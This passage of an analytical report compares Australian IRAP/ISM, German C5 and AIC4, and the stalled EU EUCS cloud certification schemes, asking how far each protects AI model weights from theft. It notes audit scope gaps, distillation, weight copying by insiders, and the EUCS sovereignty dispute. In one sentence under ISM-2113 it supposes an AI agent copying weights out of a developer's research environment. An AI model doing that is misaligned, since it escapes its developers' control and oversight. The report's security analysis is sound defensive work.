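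Neither document contains an overall verdict. Assessors explain what might happen because of a weakness, but they must not rate the risk or state that the system complies with the ISM. ASD reasons that risk is a business matter, and that a statement of compliance would interfere with the agency's own judgement. The same weakness can matter more to one agency than to another, so an agency that uses an assistant to summarise published reports could accept a gap in logging that would be unacceptable to one that uses it on police intelligence.

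Suppliers' announcements vary in accuracy. *Now Available* (Anderson, 2026), which announces Microsoft's latest assessments, describes IRAP correctly. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) announcement *2026 Phase 1a IRAP report is now available on AWS Artifact* (Chang, 2026) refers to an "ASD certified" assessor, but ASD's term is "endorsed".

#### The agency's decision

For a commercial service, the authorising officer is the chief information security officer of the agency that will use it, or a delegate. The officer receives the assessment report with the system's security plan, its plans for incidents, changes and monitoring, and a list of remaining work. The officer can then authorise the system, authorise it with an expiry date or limits on its functions, ask for more work, or refuse. An agency may authorise some or all of the services the assessor examined, but no others.

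ASD expects monitoring to continue after authorisation and expects a new assessment if the supplier changes any controls. According to Anderson, Microsoft has its platform reassessed every 24 months. AI developers release new models much more often, so an agency may be using a model that did not exist at the last assessment.

An authorising officer could make approval depend on how well the developer protects its weights. One good reason to do so is that someone who steals the weights can test attacks on a private copy of the model and use the successful ones against the agency's assistant. But the officer's task is to judge the risks of operating the system, and a theft from a research cluster looks like the developer's problem. The officer would have to raise it without prompting from the IRAP report.

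### Can the agency trust the assessor?

The arrangement is open to criticism because suppliers choose and pay their own assessors. An assessor who finds many faults may not be hired again, and a supplier can look for one with a reputation for leniency. The lack of a pass mark removes some of this pressure, since suppliers can't buy a certificate, but a report listing many ineffective controls is still bad for sales.

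ASD checks the assessors' work. Under the *IRAP Quality Assurance Framework* (2026), it may ask for any report and its controls matrix, and customers may not use a confidentiality agreement to refuse. ASD puts every new assessor on a watch list ("assessor of interest") and reviews their first report. It can also add experienced assessors, and gives incomplete testing, poor documents and inaccurate reporting as typical reasons. While on the list, they must send ASD everything they produce.

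If a fault in a report could mislead an authorising officer, ASD rates it as severe and the assessor must correct the report immediately. An assessor who repeatedly makes severe errors and doesn't improve can lose ASD's endorsement permanently. To renew, assessors also normally have to submit at least two assessments for review in each two-year period. Someone who has done too little work to qualify may retake the course instead, but only once.

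These checks should catch careless work, but they don't remove the commercial incentive, because the supplier still makes the choice. ASD's reviewers also work mainly from the assessor's documents and do not repeat the tests. One quality standard is relevant to the boundary, because it says an assessment must not miss components that could affect the authorising officer's decision. A reviewer could use it to challenge an assessor who had left out an important database. The reviewer would have a much weaker case for insisting that a training cluster be included, since the standard's test is what the agency's officer needs to know.

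### The AI controls in the ISM

ASD has added controls on AI to every edition of the ISM since September 2025. The trade publication IDM, in *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* (2026), describes the June 2026 edition as treating AI as a system to protect, a participant in writing software and a tool for defenders. The controls, most of which are in ASD's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), mainly concern a model's inputs and outputs, although protecting AI systems would seem to include protecting their weights.

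| Control | Added | What ASD recommends |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-2072 | September 2025 | Store models in a file format that cannot run code |
| ISM-2086 | December 2025 | Verify the source and integrity of models, their structures and weights |
| ISM-2087, ISM-2088 | December 2025 | Check where training data comes from and whether it is reliable |
| ISM-2089 to ISM-2091 | December 2025 | Monitor a model's performance; limit its queries and use of resources |
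| GOV-08 | March 2026 | Make the board or executive committee accountable for secure, human-supervised AI |
| ISM-2095 | March 2026 | Stop staff from giving unapproved AI agents access to sensitive systems from their own devices |
| ISM-2103 | March 2026 | Do not train models on an organisation's data without the owner's informed consent |
| ISM-2112 | June 2026 | Stop AI applications that process classified data from directly accessing public sources |
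| ISM-2123 | June 2026 | Delete prompts and answers when a user removes a chat |
| ISM-2133 to ISM-2135 | September 2026 | Give each AI agent its own identity and keep a register of what it can access |
| ISM-2156 to ISM-2159 | September 2026 | Limit AI agents' tools and permissions, distrust content they retrieve, and log their actions |

#### Weights in the AI controls

ISM-2086 is the only one of these controls that mentions weights. It appears under the heading of model poisoning, which means tampering with a model so that it behaves badly. To meet the control, an organisation might compare a digital fingerprint of the file with the one the developer published. This protects users from a corrupted copy of the model. It does not stop theft, and a developer could still meet the control after its weights were stolen, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

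ISM-2072 is also about model files. Some older formats can carry hidden code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, and ASD's *September 2025 changes* (2025) introduced the control to rule out those formats. The control protects the computer that loads the model, but it doesn't make the file harder for a thief to copy.

ISM-2090, which limits the rate of queries, comes closest to protecting the developer's property. ASD explains that attackers can use unlimited queries to clone a model's behaviour and so steal intellectual property. American agencies accused Chinese firms of this practice, known as distillation, in September 2026. Limiting queries makes distillation slower and more expensive, but it does not stop an intruder who has reached the server from copying the weight file directly.

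The March 2026 additions address concerns other than the protection of model weights. According to ASD's *March 2026 changes* (2026), GOV-08 makes an organisation's leaders responsible for ensuring that AI is secure and controllable. A board could reasonably take this to include keeping the weights safe, but the principle contains no specific measures. ISM-2103 protects customer data from the developer, and ISM-2095 protects an agency's systems from the AI tools its staff use.

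ISM-2113, a September 2026 change, recommends that AI applications get a person's approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. ASD's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) gives moving data outside the system as an example, and suggests approval by two people for the most serious actions. This would be a useful safeguard against an AI agent copying weights from a developer's research environment, but it doesn't apply to a human researcher who copies them.

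#### Help from the general controls

The rest of the ISM would do more to protect model weights than the AI controls do, wherever an assessor applied it. The cyber security principles, which ASD revised in March 2026, call for a central, continually updated record of an organisation's assets, encryption of stored data, and networks divided into zones that allow only authorised and monitored traffic in and out. Cyber Essentials requires neither an asset inventory nor controls of this kind on outgoing traffic. The ISM principles do not call for a cap on the volume of data leaving the machines that hold a model.

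Two older controls on software development could also help protect model weights. ISM-1422 recommends preventing unauthorised access to the "authoritative source for software", the protected store from which developers take their code and components. ASD defines software artefacts broadly enough to include any file that the development process uses, so a saved model might count as one. This is a generous reading, though, and developers may well keep terabytes of weights outside their code store.

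The other control, ISM-1420, allows data from a live service into a development environment only if that environment is at least as secure as the live one. If an agency let a developer train on its staff's conversations, the training environment would have to be at least as secure as the assessed service, and the assessor would have good reason to examine it. Agencies will usually refuse, as they should, but this keeps the training environment out of the assessment.

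#### Whom the controls bind

ASD describes the ISM as advice that organisations must follow only if legislation or a lawful direction requires it. Government policy requires agencies to use it. A private developer has no such general duty, and meets the controls because it wants to sell to agencies and knows that an assessor will check. This incentive doesn't extend to systems outside the assessment.

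Within the boundary, responsibility depends on what each party does. Agencies have to write the policy on staff use of general-purpose AI that ASD's *December 2025 changes* (2025) recommended as ISM-2074, and configure the AI applications on their own computers (ISM-2112 and ISM-2113). The software development controls apply to whoever builds the AI application or model, and ASD states that they cover model development as well. ISM-2086 can therefore apply to a developer releasing a model and to an agency that downloads one. ASD has written controls suitable for a training environment, but no one is required to have that environment assessed.

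### H2O AI Cloud and AWS

H2O.ai, an American company, sells a platform on which organisations build and run their own AI applications. In September 2026 it announced that H2O AI Cloud had completed an IRAP assessment against the PROTECTED controls in the March 2026 edition of the ISM. By then ASD had published the June edition, but the assessment still met the rules, which require assessors to start with the latest edition and allow them to finish one edition behind. The assessment would have included GOV-08, ISM-2095, ISM-2103 and the earlier AI controls, but not the AI controls that ASD added in June.

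The controls matrix for H2O AI Cloud should therefore have an entry for ISM-2086, which covers the source and integrity of weights. An agency that trains a fraud-detection model on the platform would also have its own weights inside the assessed service, where the ordinary rules on access and encryption protect them as customer data. An IRAP assessment can cover the training environment here because training is part of what the company sells. The assessor could leave out the machines on which H2O.ai develops its own models if the service doesn't depend on them.

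According to Chang, a full assessment completed in June 2026 raised the number of AWS services assessed at PROTECTED by four, to 167. Assessors must evaluate each service against the controls that apply to it, but they can examine together any arrangements the services share, such as logging. If a developer trains a model on these services, the assessment report covers AWS's part of the work but not the developer's own staff and settings.

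Chang adds that the documents AWS prepared for customers address the September 2025 edition of the ISM. By June 2026 ASD had published at least two newer editions, and ASD requires a supplementary assessment against the current one when an assessment takes that long. The assessor may have done this, and the documents may name only the edition in use when the work began. If not, the results would cover ISM-2072 but omit the AI controls added in December and March, one of which is the only AI control that mentions weights. Two services can both have been "assessed at PROTECTED" in 2026 against different lists of AI controls, so an agency comparing them needs to check the edition as well as the level.

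## Germany: the C5 catalogue and its AI supplement

A German buyer, like an Australian agency, works from a long report by an examiner the cloud provider has hired. In Germany the examiner is an auditor, usually from an accountancy firm, who tests one service against the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5). The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cyber security authority, published C5 in 2016 and revised it in 2020 and April 2026. In 2021 BSI added AIC4, a supplement for AI services that covers how a model is developed as well as how it is used.

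C5 exists to protect the information of a service's customers. A C5 audit covers a training cluster only if the developer describes it as part of the service, and even then the main criterion on privileged staff access would not cover many of the people who could copy the weights.

### How a provider obtains an attestation

BSI sets security objectives and lets providers choose how to reach them, because cloud systems differ too much for one list of technical measures to suit them all. BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020), which auditors may still use until June 2027, has 17 domains, including staff, physical security, access rights and encryption. Its basic criteria are the minimum for information with normal protection needs. Providers that want customers with more sensitive information can ask the auditor to test additional criteria.

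The provider first writes a system description. It names the service, lists the components that deliver it, such as servers and databases, and explains the provider's controls for developing and running the service. It also states where customers' data is and which country's courts have jurisdiction over the provider. The provider may not omit or distort anything relevant to the criteria. If it thinks a criterion doesn't apply, it has to explain why, and the auditor judges whether the criterion is irrelevant or the provider fails to meet it. The provider's management then signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate.

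The auditor tests whether that statement is true. BSI asks for "reasonable assurance", the higher of the two levels of confidence defined in ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of matters other than accounts. A provider with poor documentation can choose a "direct" audit, in which the auditor gathers the facts by interviewing staff and reading records.

#### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

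In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitable and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period. Under one C5 criterion, for example, a provider must adjust or withdraw an administrator's privileged access within 48 hours of a change of job. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might read the procedure and look at the software that carries it out. For a Type 2 report, the auditor could check when each administrator who changed jobs during the period lost access. BSI considers only Type 2 reports meaningful enough to show that a provider's controls are suitable, and thinks Type 1 should be limited to a service's first audit.

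Suppose the auditor finds that one administrator kept access for nine days. The auditor asks management for the cause, considers how the provider reacted, and looks for another control that made up for the lapse, such as close monitoring of the account. If there was one, the provider may still meet the criterion and get a clean opinion. Otherwise the auditor may have to qualify the opinion. The report includes the deviation in both cases, so a report with a clean opinion can still contain several deviations. It also includes the provider's account of who noticed the deviation, whether it had come up in an earlier audit and when a remedy will be in place, but the auditor doesn't check that account.

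#### Customers and subcontractors

Customers are responsible for some of the controls. BSI lists "corresponding criteria" for customers alongside many of its criteria for providers, and the provider must state in the system description which customer controls it relies on. The auditor checks that this statement is reasonable but doesn't visit the customers.

Providers can choose between two methods of covering subcontractors. Under the inclusive method, the system description includes the subcontractor's controls, and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the provider describes what the subcontractor does and how the provider monitors it, and the auditor tests only the monitoring. An AI developer that runs its assistant in a large cloud company's data centres would probably use the carve-out method, and a buyer would then also need the cloud company's own C5 report.

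A supplier counts as a subcontractor only if its work matters to customers' understanding of the criteria and the provider needs the supplier's controls to meet them. BSI presumes that outside data centres that deliver the service meet this test, and says that suppliers such as cleaning firms and advertising agencies typically don't. A company that rents out computing purely for training probably wouldn't count either, even though the weights are on its machines.

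#### The auditor's independence

Providers choose their auditors, and BSI neither takes part in the choice nor checks the reports, according to its *C5 introduction*. Australia's ASD reviews some of its assessors' reports, so it has more ways than BSI to catch a lenient assessor. C5 audit supervisors should have three years' experience of IT audits or one of several professional certificates. German auditors have a professional duty of independence, but their client is the provider, not the provider's customers, and they may limit their liability by contract as long as the report mentions it. BSI advises customers to get the report every year and analyse it themselves.

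### Whose information C5 protects

In C5, BSI defines information security as the protection of customers' information that the cloud service processes, stores or transmits. This definition does not cover the provider's own secrets. The asset management domain does not add them either, because BSI uses "assets" as a synonym for system components, meaning the things under the provider's control that the service needs to keep information secure, such as firewalls, load balancers and servers. A model that reads every document a customer uploads could arguably count as a component, but an auditor would then ask whether the model endangers the documents, not whether someone could steal the model.

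The rules on incidents use the same definition. In a Type 2 report, the provider must disclose significant incidents in which the service was less available than promised, outsiders gained access to customers' stored data, or the data lost its integrity. A thief who copied only the weights would cause none of these, so the provider would not have to disclose the theft.

Weights on a rented training cluster count as customer data, as they do under the UK principles, and this makes C5 much more useful to the developer. The cloud company must strictly separate the weights from other customers' data on shared memory, processors and storage. If its staff access unencrypted weights without the developer's consent, it must tell the developer within 72 hours, unless the contract excludes such notices. An additional criterion requires staff to get consent beforehand. These rules give good protection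 against dishonest employees of the cloud company, but not against dishonest employees of the developer.

### One criterion and three system descriptions

IDM-06, a basic criterion in the 2020 edition, requires providers to assign privileged access to named individuals, limit its duration according to the risk, and restrict it to what each person needs for their work. Providers must also log what these people do, monitor the logs automatically for signs of misuse, and alert staff who can assess anything suspicious without delay. If a developer applied these rules to every researcher on its training cluster, an insider would find it considerably harder to copy a model unnoticed.

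BSI defines privileged access narrowly, though. Staff have it if they can read or alter customers' data that is unencrypted or that the provider can decrypt, or if they can change live systems in a way that could endanger customers' data. Whether anyone on a training cluster has such access depends on what the cluster does for the service.

Imagine a developer that sells an assistant to a German hospital group. It could describe the service in at least three ways.

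| What the developer describes | Who on the training cluster has privileged access under IDM-06 |
|---|---|
| The assistant alone, which receives finished models from elsewhere | Nobody |
| The assistant, plus a service that fine-tunes models on the hospitals' documents in the cluster | Anyone who can read those documents |
| The assistant, plus the systems that train its models and release them into live use | Anyone who can change the live assistant through those systems |

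Under the first description, the auditor asks who has privileged access to the machines that run the assistant. The auditor then picks some of these people and checks who approved their access, when it expires and whether the logs record their activity. A researcher who can copy the next model from the cluster isn't on the list. Leaving the researcher out isn't a deviation, because the researcher can't read a hospital document or change the assistant.

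In the second description, the cluster holds hospital documents. Researchers who can read them have privileged access, so the developer must log their activities, which would include opening a file of weights. However, the developer decides which events trigger an alert, and BSI does not require an alert when weights are copied. The developer could also fine-tune on a small separate cluster, which would be sensible for the hospitals' privacy and would take the main cluster out of the audit again.

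The third description is the broadest. The developer could justify it because the catalogue requires a provider to describe how it develops a service as well as how it runs it. IDM-06 would then apply to an engineer who can put a new model into live use, but not to a researcher who can only read the training snapshots, even though read access is enough to steal them.

Another criterion, IDM-09, widens the gap. It requires staff to use a second login factor for the production environment, but BSI lists the same requirement for other environments only as an additional criterion. A developer that chose the basic criteria could therefore protect a training cluster outside the production environment with passwords alone and still get a clean opinion. Cyber Essentials, an otherwise much lighter scheme, is stricter on this point.

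The hospital group can at least see which description the developer chose, because the report includes it. The trade magazine cloudmagazin advises readers to assess a C5 report by the scope of the audit.

### The 2026 edition

BSI published C5:2026 on 7 April 2026, with 168 criteria in 17 domains (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*, 2026). The 2020 edition had 121 criteria, according to the audit firm KPMG. BSI incorporated the requirements for the "substantial" level of EUCS, the unfinished EU scheme, whose drafters had started from C5:2020. It also divided the criteria into sub-criteria, and KPMG expects reports to give more detail on how a provider meets each requirement, deals with deviations and uses subcontractors.

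According to Digital Policy Alert, the new edition applies to audit engagements that begin on or after 1 June 2027. KPMG says it applies to assessment periods from that date. The difference matters for Type 2 reports, which cover a past period of several months, so a provider planning an audit for summer 2027 should confirm with its auditor which rule applies. Providers may adopt the new criteria earlier, but buyers will probably still be reading reports based on the 2020 edition well into 2028.

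*Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), by KolTEQ, a company that helps organisations comply, summarises the new criteria on four subjects. Some of these criteria could help protect model weights.

Many online services consist of thousands of containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Providers must keep an inventory of their containers, sign the files used to create them and scan those files for weaknesses. They must also monitor the network for unexpected data flows. An alarm triggered when a machine running a model starts sending terabytes to an unfamiliar address is among the more useful defences against weight theft, but unlike the hardware limits in RAND's SL4, it depends on someone reacting in time.

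Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. The processor sets aside an isolated area that even the cloud company's administrators can't read, and customers can check remotely which code is running there. BSI grades these checks from weak, where the provider manages them, to very strong, where the customer verifies everything. Confidential computing could protect the weights of a developer that rents its machines from the cloud company's staff and from an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. It does little to protect them from the developer's own staff, because they control the code that runs in the isolated area.

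The supply chain criteria cover the risks suppliers pose to the service and its customers. A provider must assess its suppliers before engaging them and at least once a year afterwards. It must deny them access to customer data unless a risk assessment justifies access and the customer agrees. It must also approve every update to a component before the update enters the service. A provider that builds its assistant on another company's model might have to treat that model as a component. It would then have to check each new version, but would not have to ask how well the other company protects the original.

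BSI also wants providers to prepare for quantum computers, which could break some of today's encryption. They need a transition plan, an inventory of the encryption they use, and a yearly review of the risk that someone is recording encrypted data now to decrypt it later. This threat is more serious for the hospitals than for the developer, because patients' records stay sensitive for life, while stolen weights are valuable only until better models are widely available. The same domain also makes a practical improvement to key management, with 14 controls instead of two by KPMG's count. Good key management protects weights as well as customers' files if the developer encrypts its weights and includes their keys in the audit.

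Providers must also disclose which law applies to them and to any parent company, as heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports. C5 requires only this disclosure. BSI published separate criteria on providers' independence on 27 April 2026 in C3A, a non-binding framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)* (2026).

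### Where C5 is compulsory

C5 is not binding, but some laws and buyers require it. The clearest example is Section 393 of Social Code Book V, the law on statutory health insurance, which requires a C5 attestation from those who process health data in the cloud. A Type 1 report was enough until 30 June 2025, but the law has required a Type 2 report since then, according to the advisory firm Rödl & Partner (2025). Organisations that could not meet the deadline may temporarily use other evidence, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but they must also compare their controls systematically with the basic C5 criteria.

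The imaginary developer selling to hospitals would therefore normally need a Type 2 report if its assistant handled patients' letters, and the law gives the hospitals a strong reason to ask for one. But the law's purpose is to protect patients, and a report based on the first of the three system descriptions, which leaves out the training cluster, would serve that purpose well.

Requirements vary more in other sectors. C5 is often decisive in banking, digital financial services, passport photos and government work, according to heise online, but cloudmagazin notes that cloud operators connected with critical infrastructure have no general duty to comply with it. Audits are expensive, and heise online expects mainly established companies to be able to complete them. Leading AI developers can easily afford an audit, so cost is unlikely to explain a narrow system description from one of them.

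### AIC4, the supplement for AI services

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* is dated 2 February 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. BSI wrote it for cloud services that use standard machine learning methods and improve through training data. The criteria cover security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias.

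BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) covers the whole life of an AI service, from development, testing and validation to operation. The British and Australian schemes allow an examiner to look at how a developer builds its models, but AIC4 is designed around that work. An auditor who tests a chat assistant against AIC4 has to examine the processes that produced the assistant's model. The audit still concerns a particular service, so it does not cover models that the developer uses only in-house.

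AIC4 is voluntary. BSI suggests considering it if machine learning could affect the security of a service, or if customers need to know how the provider uses machine learning. An AIC4 audit produces a report like the one for C5, and customers need both reports to be fully informed. KPMG, which offers AIC4 audits, states that a provider must have a valid C5 attestation first, but BSI would in principle accept a comparable catalogue in place of C5.

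#### Reliable behaviour or protection from theft?

Most of AIC4 is about whether a model behaves reliably. The robustness criteria require a provider to analyse what could happen if its model reacts badly to unusual or hostile inputs, and to take measures to make the model more robust. The report then describes to customers how robust the service is and where its limits are. BSI considers bias only where it affects information security. For explainability, the provider itself assesses whether users need explanations of the model's answers, then acts on that assessment.

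The criterion closest to weight protection is SR-02. It requires providers to extend C5's systematic risk management to AI-specific attacks, which an ordinary security team might overlook. BSI mentions data extraction attacks, in which someone queries a model until it reveals parts of its training data. Distillation would fit in the same category.

Copying a file of weights from a server, by contrast, is ordinary data theft, and the same attack would work on any other file. BSI put only AI-specific criteria into AIC4 and leaves ordinary IT security to C5. C5 protects customers' information and does not treat a provider's own weights as something to protect for their own sake, so neither catalogue specifically addresses this kind of theft.

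A determined auditor could narrow this gap. Someone who has stolen the weights can try to extract training data from them without query limits or monitoring. A provider that takes SR-02 seriously should therefore treat theft of the weights as a route to theft of the data, at least if the training data is sensitive. DM-02, one of the data management criteria, also helps because it requires a provider to control access to training and input data, and developers often keep snapshots of a model on the same systems. Both arguments depend on the need to protect the data, however, so they would be weak for a model trained on public text.

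A comparison by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is more favourable to AIC4. The alliance's catalogue of AI controls lists the protection of model weights among the threats it addresses. The alliance compared these controls with AIC4 and found no gap for 210 of them, a partial gap for 34 and a full gap for three, a closer match than it found for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. The totals don't show whether weight protection is among the 210. Even if it is, overlap between two lists of controls is weaker evidence than a criterion requiring developers to prevent their weights from being copied, and BSI's explanation of AIC4 mentions no such criterion.

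#### Audits so far and plans for a revision

There is no official list of services that have undergone an AIC4 audit. Providers don't report audits or their results to BSI, and no certification procedure exists. A buyer can learn of an audit only from the provider or its auditor. KPMG's marketing refers to "AIC4 certification", but the firm can deliver only an audit report. KPMG's continued advertising suggests that it expects some demand for these audits, but doesn't show whether any leading AI developer has commissioned one.

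The catalogue is also out of date. BSI wrote it for methods such as random forests and deep neural networks, and for tasks such as classifying images or processing language. BSI states that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was not an explicit focus and that the criteria would need adapting for it. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train leading models.

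BSI once intended to deal with this in a revision, and its explanation of the catalogue still contains that promise. But according to the same document, BSI has since decided not to update AIC4 because international work on criteria and methods for testing AI is still moving quickly. It has meanwhile produced two sector-specific catalogues, one on generative AI in public administration and one on AI systems in finance. usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* introduces them. BSI also hopes that AIC4 will contribute to future European certification schemes.

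## The EU cloud certification scheme and the dispute that stopped it

The European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), which started from Germany's C5, was supposed to give cloud services one security certificate valid across the EU. The European Commission asked for the scheme in December 2019 but seven years later still hasn't adopted it, mainly because governments disagree about whether a security certificate should depend on who owns a cloud provider and which country's courts can give it orders.

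### How the EU makes a scheme

The Cybersecurity Act, an EU regulation from 2019, set up a common procedure for certifying the security of digital products, services and processes. The Commission asks ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft a scheme. ENISA writes the draft with outside experts and then gets an opinion from the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which represents the national authorities. Finally, the Commission turns the draft into an implementing act, a binding law that fills in the details of an existing regulation.

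Member states have a second say at this last stage, through a committee that votes on the Commission's text. *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the think tank cep, explains that the Commission can't adopt a scheme until the committee has given its opinion. If the committee rejects the text, the Commission must amend it or go to an appeal committee, and a second rejection is final. The European Parliament has no vote on individual schemes. In October 2023, members of its industry committee tried to gain more influence by amending a related bill, Agence Europe's *Cybersecurity* reported.

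Certification is voluntary unless EU or national law makes it compulsory. The NIS 2 Directive, the EU's main law on the security of important organisations, already lets governments require hospitals, banks, energy companies, public administrations and many others to use certified services. The Commission may do the same for whole categories of organisation if it finds their security inadequate. Public bodies can also favour certified services when they award contracts. Companies fought hard over the scheme because a provider that couldn't get the top certificate might lose whole groups of customers.

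Adopting an EU scheme also ends the national schemes that cover the same ground. The Commission sets the date, and national certificates issued before then stay valid until they expire. A government may keep a conflicting scheme only exceptionally, for reasons of national cybersecurity. Eckhardt and Hoffmann count C5 among the differing schemes that EUCS was meant to harmonise. Germany has prepared for the change by including the requirements for the middle EUCS level in C5:2026. France had more to lose, because its scheme, SecNumCloud, contains sovereignty requirements that an EU scheme might not.

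### What EUCS would certify

ENISA designed EUCS for all kinds of cloud services, from rented computing power to finished software, so an AI assistant that a developer runs for its customers could qualify. A certificate would last three years and could be renewed. Eckhardt and Hoffmann support the idea in principle because a trustworthy certificate would help buyers identify secure services. Buyers can't easily do this now, so they won't pay extra for security, and providers have little reason to invest in it.

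The Cybersecurity Act defines three levels of assurance by the attacker a service should withstand, and sets a minimum examination for each.

| EUCS level | What the service should withstand | Minimum examination |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of technical documents |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known flaws; tests that security functions work |
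| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same, plus simulated attacks by skilled testers |

Private certification bodies can issue certificates at the two lower levels. At the high level, the national cybersecurity authority issues the certificate itself or authorises a certification body to do so. BSI has no such role under C5.

The European standards body CEN published the technical requirements in 2024 as CEN/TS 18026, a specification it developed from the list of controls in ENISA's draft. The "three-level approach" in its title means that each subject, such as encryption or staff access, has a set of requirements that grows from one level to the next. In ENISA's drafts, the letter at the end of a requirement's code shows the lowest level at which it applies. CO-05.1B, a rule about contracts, applies from the basic level upwards, while requirements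 with codes ending in H apply only at the high level.

CEN can publish a technical specification with less agreement than a full European standard requires. Even without EUCS, a provider can compare its controls with CEN/TS 18026, and any national authority can borrow from it. But a provider that follows the specification can't claim an EU certificate, because there is no EU scheme for issuing one.

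### How ownership entered the drafts

ENISA's first draft, in December 2020, had almost nothing on sovereignty. ENISA stated that the scheme should not restrict where providers keep data or which law applies to them. Providers only had to disclose both, for instance by listing the locations of all components that store or process customers' data. At the high assurance level, they also had to document where support staff worked, and this information would appear with the certificate.

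Drafts that leaked in 2022 already contained sovereignty requirements, and governments were arguing about them that year, although Eckhardt and Hoffmann date the first specific ones to the draft of May 2023. The 2023 draft put the requirements in a separate annex, Annex J, and divided the high level in two, which produced four "evaluation levels", CS-EL1 to CS-EL4. Contracts at every level had to be under the law of a member state, with disputes going only to courts or arbitrators in the EU. The other requirements applied to the top two levels.

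| Subject | CS-EL3 | CS-EL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign legal orders | Assess the risk from non-EU law; promise by contract to consider only requests based on EU or national law | The same, plus technical and organisational measures to make sure that the provider doesn't comply with other requests |
| Location | Offer customers at least one option with every location in the EU | Keep all customer data in the EU and run the service from there, with narrow exceptions for support |
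| Staff access to customer data | Only staff in the EU, or staff whom a vetted employee living in the EU supervises | The same |
| Headquarters | No condition | Registered office and global headquarters in the EU |
| Ownership | No condition | No effective control by companies from outside the EU |

An American cloud company with data centres in Frankfurt and a German subsidiary could probably have qualified for CS-EL3. It would have had to tell customers about the remaining legal risk if they asked, and to supervise any engineers who accessed customer data from the United States. But it couldn't have qualified for CS-EL4, however much it spent on security, because its global headquarters was outside the EU.

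ENISA took the meaning of "control" in the ownership condition from EU merger law, under which a company controls another if it can exercise decisive influence over it. A shareholder can do that with less than half the shares, for example through a veto over the budget. A French AI developer with large American investors would therefore have needed to check those investors' rights as well as the size of their shareholdings.

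ENISA intended CS-EL4 for the most sensitive services, including those handling government deliberations, defence, foreign policy and court proceedings, as well as medical records and business secrets such as production methods and industrial strategies. The category covered a great deal of ordinary business, which alarmed companies that might one day have to buy services at that level.

### Who wanted the requirements

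France led the governments in favour, with support from Italy and Spain. The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were prominent opponents. Several member states opposed the proposal in the Council in October 2023, according to Hartholt (2023) in *EU weert Amerikaanse cloud toch niet* ("EU will not keep American cloud out after all").

European companies disagreed about the ownership rules. Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange were among 18 that protested in April 2024 when ENISA dropped the rules. Some of the 18 sell cloud services and would have gained customers. Airbus mainly buys such services, so its support is better evidence that some users wanted the protection. The large American providers stood to lose most and opposed the rules, partly through trade associations such as CCIA Europe. Some European business groups also opposed them because their members rely on American clouds.

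#### Orders from a foreign court

The argument for the requirements begins with the fact that a government can order the company that runs a data centre to hand over a file, instead of breaking in to get it. The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, settled a dispute over whether American investigators could demand emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

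Supporters weren't satisfied with European data centres because an American court can order an American parent company to retrieve a file from its subsidiary in Frankfurt if it is able to. If the company has promised in a contract to refuse, it would have to break either the contract or US law, and nobody can be sure which it would choose. For the customer, a document taken with a court order has leaked, just as it would have through a software flaw. One of the Cybersecurity Act's objectives is to protect data against unauthorised access and disclosure, so supporters could reasonably argue that a security scheme should cover legal orders.

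They also had good evidence that Europe depends on American providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 65% of the EU cloud market, according to figures that Eckhardt and Hoffmann cite, and European providers' share keeps falling. The Commission warned in 2020 that this dependence could give other countries unwanted access to Europeans' data. European telecoms regulators added in 2024 that foreign providers' services might be disrupted and that customers find it hard to switch.

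The evidence of actual harm is weaker. In June 2025, a Microsoft France representative told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, but he also said that no such transfer had ever happened. His testimony confirms that the legal power exists, but not that investigators often use it against European governments. Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators generally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of files, and the provider can challenge an order in court. Supporters can answer that a ministry must plan for what a foreign government could do in a crisis.

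Encryption partly solves this problem. If the customer alone holds the keys, the provider can only hand over unreadable files. This works well for stored archives, but an AI model can only summarise a document if the text is unencrypted somewhere in the provider's system. Confidential computing can hide that text from the provider's administrators, though the customer must then trust the design of the chip. The legal argument is therefore stronger for AI services than for storage.

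#### Cost, choice and security

Opponents replied that none of this makes a service technically more secure. The location of a provider's headquarters doesn't affect how quickly it installs updates or whether its encryption works. Under the 2023 draft, a well-defended American service would have received a lower certificate than a European one with the same controls, and a buyer who wanted protection from criminals could have wrongly concluded that the European service was safer. Large American companies also have more money to spend on security teams than most of their European competitors. If the rules had pushed hospitals towards small providers with weaker defences, the hospitals could have reduced the small risk of a court order but increased the much larger risk of a break-in.

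The ownership rule was also an imperfect protection against the CLOUD Act. The law applies to companies under US jurisdiction, which can include a provider headquartered in Europe if it does enough business in the United States. The technical measures that ENISA wanted at CS-EL4 would have addressed this more directly by making providers unable to comply with US orders for data.

Three companies hold 65% of the market, so a rule excluding all of them from the top level would also leave customers with fewer services to choose from and probably higher prices. Eckhardt and Hoffmann are sympathetic to European sovereignty, but they find the requirements legally problematic and accept that they would have economic disadvantages. They examine, among other questions, whether the Cybersecurity Act allows such rules in a certification scheme and whether the rules conflict with international trade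 law.

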